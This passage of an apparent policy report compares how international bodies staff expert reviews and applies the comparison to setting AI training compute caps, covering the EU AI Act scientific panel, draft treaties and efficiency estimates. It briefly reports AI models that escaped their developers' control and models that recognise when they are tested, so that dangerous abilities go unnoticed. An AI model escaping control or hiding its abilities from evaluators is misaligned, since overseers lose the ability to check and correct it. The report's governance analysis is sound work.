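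The preparatory commission recommended independent individuals, but in June 1946 the Council gave the seats to states, which would each send a representative. The Council's members were governments, so the states that rejected the advice stood to gain from doing so. They also had a respectable reason, because the Commission was going to draft an international bill of rights that governments would have to accept. Their preference extended beyond human rights. United Nations records show, for example, that Britain proposed twelve government representatives for a Population Commission.

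The record of the UN Commission on Human Rights gives some support to each side. Its government representatives drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948. But in 1947 the Commission had declared that it had no power to act on complaints about human rights. An independent commission might have been bolder, though it too would have needed governments' permission to act on complaints. When governments later created the Human Rights Committee, which does examine complaints, they had its members serve in a personal capacity.

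Under UNESCO's original constitution, its conference elected eighteen people from among the states' delegates to serve on the Executive Board and act for the conference as a whole. It tried to include experts in the arts, humanities, sciences and education. In 1954 governments changed the rule so that members represented them. The constitution as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, in 1973 sets the Board's size at forty and makes each member a representative of their own government. The conference still elected particular people until another change in the 1990s gave the seats to states. The Board now has 58 members, according to the Netherlands Permanent Representation to UNESCO's *Governing at UNESCO*.

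The World Health Organization made a similar change by reinterpreting its constitution. Under the constitution, states with a seat on the Executive Board were to choose someone technically qualified in health, but it was unclear whether that person represented the government. In 1998 WHO's member states decided that Board members were government representatives, who should still be technically qualified. WHO's *Provisional List of members and other participants* (2024) groups members by country and lists Qatar's health minister as chair. For the Board's 159th session, WHO asked for credentials from heads of state, ministers or other government authorities.

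These documents show whom the members represent, but not whether either board's decisions changed. Some members may have followed their governments long before the rules made them government representatives. Governments probably wanted direct control of the seats because they pay for the programmes the boards oversee. WHO still appoints independent experts to its Independent Expert Oversight Advisory Committee and, when seeking members, describes independence as a criterion of "paramount importance".

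### Tax experts and tax negotiators

Whether a government prefers experts or instructed delegates can depend on which it expects to gain from, as the dispute over the UN's tax committee shows. Governments nominate the committee's 25 members, who sit as experts and advise on subjects such as model tax treaties. Developing countries spent years asking for an intergovernmental body instead, but richer countries resisted, most visibly at a UN conference in Addis Ababa in 2015.

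The richer countries had no general objection to instructed delegates. They already negotiated many international tax rules through their own officials at the OECD, so they could leave the UN committee to independent experts. Most developing countries were outside the OECD and had much less influence there. In a UN body where every state had a vote, the bloc of developing countries would hold 134 of the 193 votes, or about 69 per cent. The same bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating members of the UN's AI panel, and richer states again resisted.

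Self-interest does not make the developing countries' argument wrong. Tax rules determine which country collects tax from a company that operates in several, and governments have a good claim to negotiate those rules themselves. An economist can estimate how much revenue a rule would shift between countries, but has no special authority to say which country deserves it. The richer countries' preference for experts is also weak evidence that experts would handle the subject better.

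Developing countries have since won much of the argument about where to negotiate. Government delegates are now drafting a UN tax convention, which *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes as an attempt to build a new global architecture for taxation. Eurodad, a European network of campaign groups, reported in September that the leaders of the talks had published drafts of three binding agreements, with about a year left before the deadline (*UN Tax Convention negotiations*, 2026).

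At the August session in New York, delegates moved on to line-by-line drafting without settling who may tax what or how much authority the OECD should keep, according to Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026). The talks then moved to Nairobi for a sixth session, which Tax Justice Network's *Tax Justice in Nairobi* (2026) listed for just after 28 November. Developing countries now have delegates and votes in the negotiations, but the convention can change how richer governments tax only if those governments join it.

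## What this means for reviewers of AI compute thresholds

No treaty limits AI training yet, so no technical body reviews such a limit. But several laws and draft treaties contain rules for changing a compute threshold, and most leave the decision to an executive agency or to governments. The table combines examples that Scholefield and colleagues collected with a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people.

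| Law or proposal | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP | Secretary of Commerce |
| California's SB 1047 | Safety duties above 10²⁶ FLOP | Government Operations Agency |
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | A cap of 10²¹ FLOP | A meeting of states, at least once a year |
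| MIRI's draft agreement | A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | A Director-General for thirty days, then the United States and China |

The US government revoked the executive order in January 2025 and California's governor vetoed the bill, so only the European procedure is in force.

### The European Union's scientific panel

Under the AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission must amend this threshold when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it necessary, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. *Recital 173* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes this as a delegated power. The Commission drafts the change, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects in time.

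That default makes it fairly easy for the Commission to change the threshold. But as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the Act has no formula for when to change it or by how much.

A scientific panel of sixty independent experts advises the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. The Commission chose the members after an open call, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Governments do not nominate candidates, but applicants may include a statement from a national authority confirming their expertise. Each EU or European Economic Area country should have one to three nationals on the panel if suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries.

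The members serve in a personal capacity. During their term, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant facts about close family, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The Commission pays members for the tasks the AI Office gives them. The Act also bars them from seeking or taking instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Few of the bodies described earlier have all of these protections.

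The panel's main weakness is that it depends on the Commission. The Commission decides whether to renew a member's two-year term, appoints the chair after hearing the panel's recommendation, and chooses who does each paid task. A member who wants another term has some reason to avoid embarrassing the Commission, though little reason to please a government at home. The ban on company ties also lasts only as long as the term, so a member can arrive from an AI developer or leave to join one.

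The panel can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model if a majority of its members agree, but the office may close the warning without acting. Article 51 gives the panel no vote on the threshold. The panel can advise on which models pose systemic risks, and its members may start work on their own initiative, so they appear to be free to recommend a new threshold.

The European Commission's scientific panel on AI has not yet published a review of compute thresholds. Applications to join closed in September 2025, and the Commission appointed the panel's sixty members on 1 June 2026. Most of them work in universities, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Eleven come from outside the European Economic Area, including two Americans and one Chinese national.

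On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about AI models that had escaped their developers' control. It then contributed questions about these incidents, which the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November members discussed their first areas of work, which included evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Revising the threshold was not among them, although measuring compute is one of the panel's listed fields of expertise. So the panel is good evidence that a regulator can recruit independent AI experts without national nominations, but it is not yet evidence that their advice can change a threshold.

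### Two draft treaties

MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. A technical body under a Director-General would propose changes to these limits. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could change a limit immediately, but only for thirty days. Any extension would need approval from an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, either of which could veto it.

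This default works against tightening the cap. If a discovery made training four times as efficient and the Director-General cut the cap to a quarter of its level, a single veto would bring the old cap back a month later, much as an objection from the whaling countries would have restored the old quota.

The draft also gives the two countries a veto over individual training runs. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start only with written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a disagreement would stop the run. If one government blocked a lower cap, the other's inspectors could still refuse every run they considered too large. This would limit the harm from an outdated cap, but the governments would have to argue over each run, and each could retaliate against the other's developers.

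The Director-General would have some protection from both governments, because the Executive Council decides on recall by consensus and neither country could remove the Director-General alone. But reappointment after the first four-year term would also need both countries to agree, which weakens this protection. The same countries would pay for the technical body. Article III, which creates these offices, does not ban giving instructions to the Director-General or the staff.

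Miotti and Wasil's draft leaves the review to states, which would meet in Geneva at least once a year and whose delegates would normally have instructions. If training efficiency doubles every eight months, then after a year a fixed cap allows models that would have needed 2.8 times as much computation when the cap was set. Heim and Koessler argue for revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would limit the difference to about 20 per cent. A technical body could recalculate the cap that often, but diplomats could hardly meet so frequently to negotiate it.

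### Which questions are technical?

Reviewers can estimate from evidence how fast training is becoming more efficient and what a model trained with a given amount of computation can do, but how much risk to accept is a political question. A compute committee would be in the same position as the 1958 experts on nuclear tests if governments asked it for "a safe threshold" without first saying what they meant by safe.

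Even the direction of a change can depend on the political question, so two reviewers could agree on every measurement and still recommend opposite changes. Ansari cites Erben and colleagues, who recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly. Developers use more computation every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. A regulator that wants to concentrate on the most advanced models would therefore raise it, but a government that wants to stop anyone from reaching a dangerous capability would lower it as algorithms improve.

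Another political choice is who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Righetti for tests that could persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe. If tests are inconclusive, training continues under the first approach and stops under the second.

Tests of AI models' abilities are often inconclusive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. It also finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to work out each answer. Training computation is therefore a less complete measure of what a model can do. Scher and colleagues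 would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

### How fast efficiency is improving

The efficiency question is easier to express as a number, but published estimates differ considerably. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the total efficiency gain over a decade at about 3,360 times, compared with the 22,000 times it cites from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. It also suggests that the gain may have been only 20 times for very small training runs.

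If efficiency improves by a factor of G in ten years, its doubling time in months is 120 ÷ log₂ G. The last column shows what a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would become after two years if it fell at the same rate as efficiency improved.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency | Doubling time | Cap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times a year | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues | 22,000 times in ten years | 8.3 months | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
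| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, total | 3,360 times in ten years | 10.2 months | 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| The same study, for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP | 20 times in ten years | 28 months | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP |

The highest cap in the table is five times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from the last row, which is a poor guide to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP because it describes training runs a hundred million times smaller. The first three rows still differ by almost a factor of two.

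Progress is also less even than a steady doubling time suggests. According to the same study, 72 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A cap that fell at a steady rate could therefore be too strict for years and then much too loose after one discovery.

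*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to measure progress. Researchers can look for later models that match an earlier one with less computation, or for models that do better with the same computation. A committee reviewing a cap needs the first measurement. But the study had too few suitable models to test whether efficiency grows faster at larger scales, which the last row of the table depends on.

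All these estimates describe the past. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will speed up dramatically if AI systems accelerate AI research, and the EU panel discussed this possibility at its October meeting. Reviewers would have to judge how much weight to give it, and experts could disagree in good faith.

### A worked example with 21 reviewers

As an illustration, suppose governments cap training compute at 10²⁴ FLOP and agree to halve the cap each time training efficiency doubles. This keeps the capability of the best model anyone may train roughly constant. A committee of 21 reviewers estimates the doubling time. Fourteen report the true figure, 8 months. Seven report 24 months because their governments want the cap to fall slowly.

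If the committee adopts a doubling time of d months, the cap after t months is:

10²⁴ × 2^(−t/d) FLOP

After two years, the cap has halved three times if efficiency is assumed to double every 8 months, but only once if it is assumed to double every 24 months. Efficiency has actually risen eightfold by then, so the last column of the table multiplies each cap by eight to show how much computation a developer would have needed at the start to train an equally capable model.

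| How the committee decides | Doubling time adopted | Cap after two years | Equivalent at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, seven members under pressure | 8 months | 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Mean, seven members under pressure | 13.3 months | About 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | About 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Median, eleven members under pressure | 24 months | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Consensus, any disagreement | None | 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

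The seven members don't change the cap under the median, but they more than double it under the mean, and they could raise it further by exaggerating. If they reported 60 months instead of 24, the mean would rise to about 25 months and the cap would be 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is looser than the cap eleven members would get under the median by reporting 24 months.

The mean is also weak because the result depends on which quantity the committee averages. Averaging the doubling times gives a cap of 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, averaging the caps each reviewer calculates gives 2.5 × 10²³, and averaging the number of doublings per year gives 2.0 × 10²³. The median gives 1.25 × 10²³ for all three quantities, so nobody can gain by arguing about which one to use.

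Voting on a proposed figure is also more fragile than taking the median. Under a two-thirds rule, the fourteen honest members have just enough votes to adopt 8 months, so losing one of them to pressure would block adoption.

Eleven members are enough to control the median, and governments could secure them by selecting experts who sincerely expect slow progress. Such experts would be hard to expose because a reviewer who reports 24 months could cite the published figure for very small training runs. The committee can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on the scale of training the estimate must cover and asking reviewers to publish their calculations.

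Overestimating progress also does harm. If efficiency doubled every 24 months but the committee assumed it doubled every 8, the cap after two years would permit only a quarter of what governments had agreed to allow, measured in computation at the starting level of efficiency. Researchers and companies would go without models that posed no extra risk. The committee should therefore check its earlier estimates against new measurements at each review and raise or lower the cap accordingly.

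### How AI differs from earlier subjects

Scher and colleagues think probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. That is more than enough for a committee of 21, and the EU found sixty qualified people without current ties to AI providers. The harder problem is that these people often work together. Ten members of the EU panel, including Yoshua Bengio, also helped write, advised on or informally reviewed the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired. A median would not correct a mistaken assumption they all shared.

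AI companies employ many of the other candidates for reviewer and could later hire someone who serves as one. A pesticide maker also has a stake in a chemical committee's findings, but outside scientists can measure how long its product lasts in soil. An AI company may be the only one that knows how much computation its latest model needed. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report, with no independent technical way to check them.

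Access to secret data could weaken the protection that a median provides. On the EU panel, a member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel to ask for a company's data, and the AI Office can refuse. If it agrees, only that member and up to two others may see the data. If the committee of 21 used the same rule, the other eighteen members might adopt the estimate of the three who had seen the data, so a government or company would need to influence only those three.

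MIRI's draft would give the technical body better data by requiring developers to hand over the code and training data for every run above 10²² FLOP. But it would also ban research into more efficient training. If most people obeyed the ban, the most important efficiency gains might be hidden ones, which would not appear in the declared runs.

A lower cap is also harder to enforce. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that as a cap falls, inspectors can keep control of known facilities, but finding hidden ones eventually becomes impractical. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. By MIRI's estimate, 16 of these chips take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly a day, so satellites alone could not enforce even the original cap.

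The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Such a group would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only three months to reach 1.25 × 10²³. A committee that lowers the cap would therefore also have to consider a lower limit on unmonitored chips. It should report its conclusions about that limit separately from its efficiency estimate. Otherwise reviewers might report slower efficiency progress because they doubt that inspectors could enforce a lower cap, much as the whaling scientists softened their advice.

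Finally, the United States and China matter far more than the other countries. Their reviewers would supply only two of the 21 estimates, but their governments could ignore the result, and no cap would work without them. Neither government's support is assured. Finland, Norway and twenty other countries have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and the EU backs the idea, but Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the US government opposes international regulation. The list of countries and organisations with nominees on the *International AI Safety Report*'s advisory panel includes China but not the United States.

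### Four ways to staff the review

Governments that distrust each other are more likely to believe independent reviewers than instructed state representatives, and a few partisans can do little to shift the median view of a large committee. The best argument against independent reviewers is that, as part-time outsiders, they would depend on companies and governments for secret data and might not meet often enough to respond to a sudden discovery. Their selection would also need strong rules.

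Instructed delegates have the advantages described earlier, including access to their governments' secret data. An estimate that both American and Chinese delegates signed would carry great weight, because each side would have had a strong reason to look for errors in the other's work. Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply similar reasoning to chip security in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same chip, which would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor.

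But a disagreement about a doubling time leaves the old cap in place, which suits whichever government wanted to delay. Two delegates also can't form a majority to outvote an exaggerated estimate. If one reports 8 months and the other 24, the midpoint is 16 and the cap after two years is about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The second delegate could raise the midpoint to 24 months by reporting 40. Delegates are therefore better suited to checking each other's facilities, as in MIRI's draft, than to estimating a trend.

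Permanent staff could work on the question every day, collect their own measurements over time and handle secret data under one set of security rules. If the organisation paid them properly, they would not depend on a government or company for income while they served. They would also react fastest to a new training method.

A permanent staff has to be recruited and funded, however. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff just before the EU gained its new enforcement powers in August. A hierarchy also gives outsiders one obvious person to pressure. Under MIRI's draft, that person would be the Director-General, whose budget and reappointment would depend on the two countries with the most to gain or lose.

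The fourth option is a two-stage design in which independent reviewers publish an estimate and governments then decide how to respond. The *International AI Safety Report* works partly in this way. Over thirty countries and organisations nominated experts to its advisory panel, but these experts gave only technical feedback, and the independent writers had full discretion over the text. Governments could therefore point out errors but not veto findings. The report is not binding and makes no policy recommendations, so governments had less reason to fight over it than they would over a cap.

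For a compute cap, permanent staff could collect the data and prepare calculations for the independent reviewers. Every reviewer should be able to examine the evidence, under security rules if necessary, before giving an individual estimate. The median estimate would then go to governments, whose delegates could openly debate how much risk to accept but could not change that estimate.

The main danger is a veto at the second stage, like the vetoes that kept chrysotile off the Rotterdam list. To avoid this, the treaty could let the cap follow the median automatically unless governments voted to stop it. MIRI's draft would need only a small change, so that the Director-General's adjustment remained in force unless both the United States and China rejected it.

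Governments might refuse to join a treaty that could tighten a limit without their consent. Japan would not promise in advance to follow the whaling scientists' advice, and the stakes here are larger. One compromise is to limit automatic changes, for example to one halving a year. With a true doubling time of 8 months, the cap would then be 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. That is twice as high as the agreed rule requires, but a quarter of what it would be under a veto. Governments could still vote for a faster cut after a sudden discovery.

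A government that failed to slow the fall of the cap would probably turn to exceptions and definitions. It could ask for a wider medical exception, for example, or a narrower definition of training. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body may permit runs above the cap for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, if the Director-General considers them safe and neither country vetoes the exception. The draft also sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. The independent reviewers should therefore also estimate how capable a model each exception would allow, before governments decide whether to grant it.
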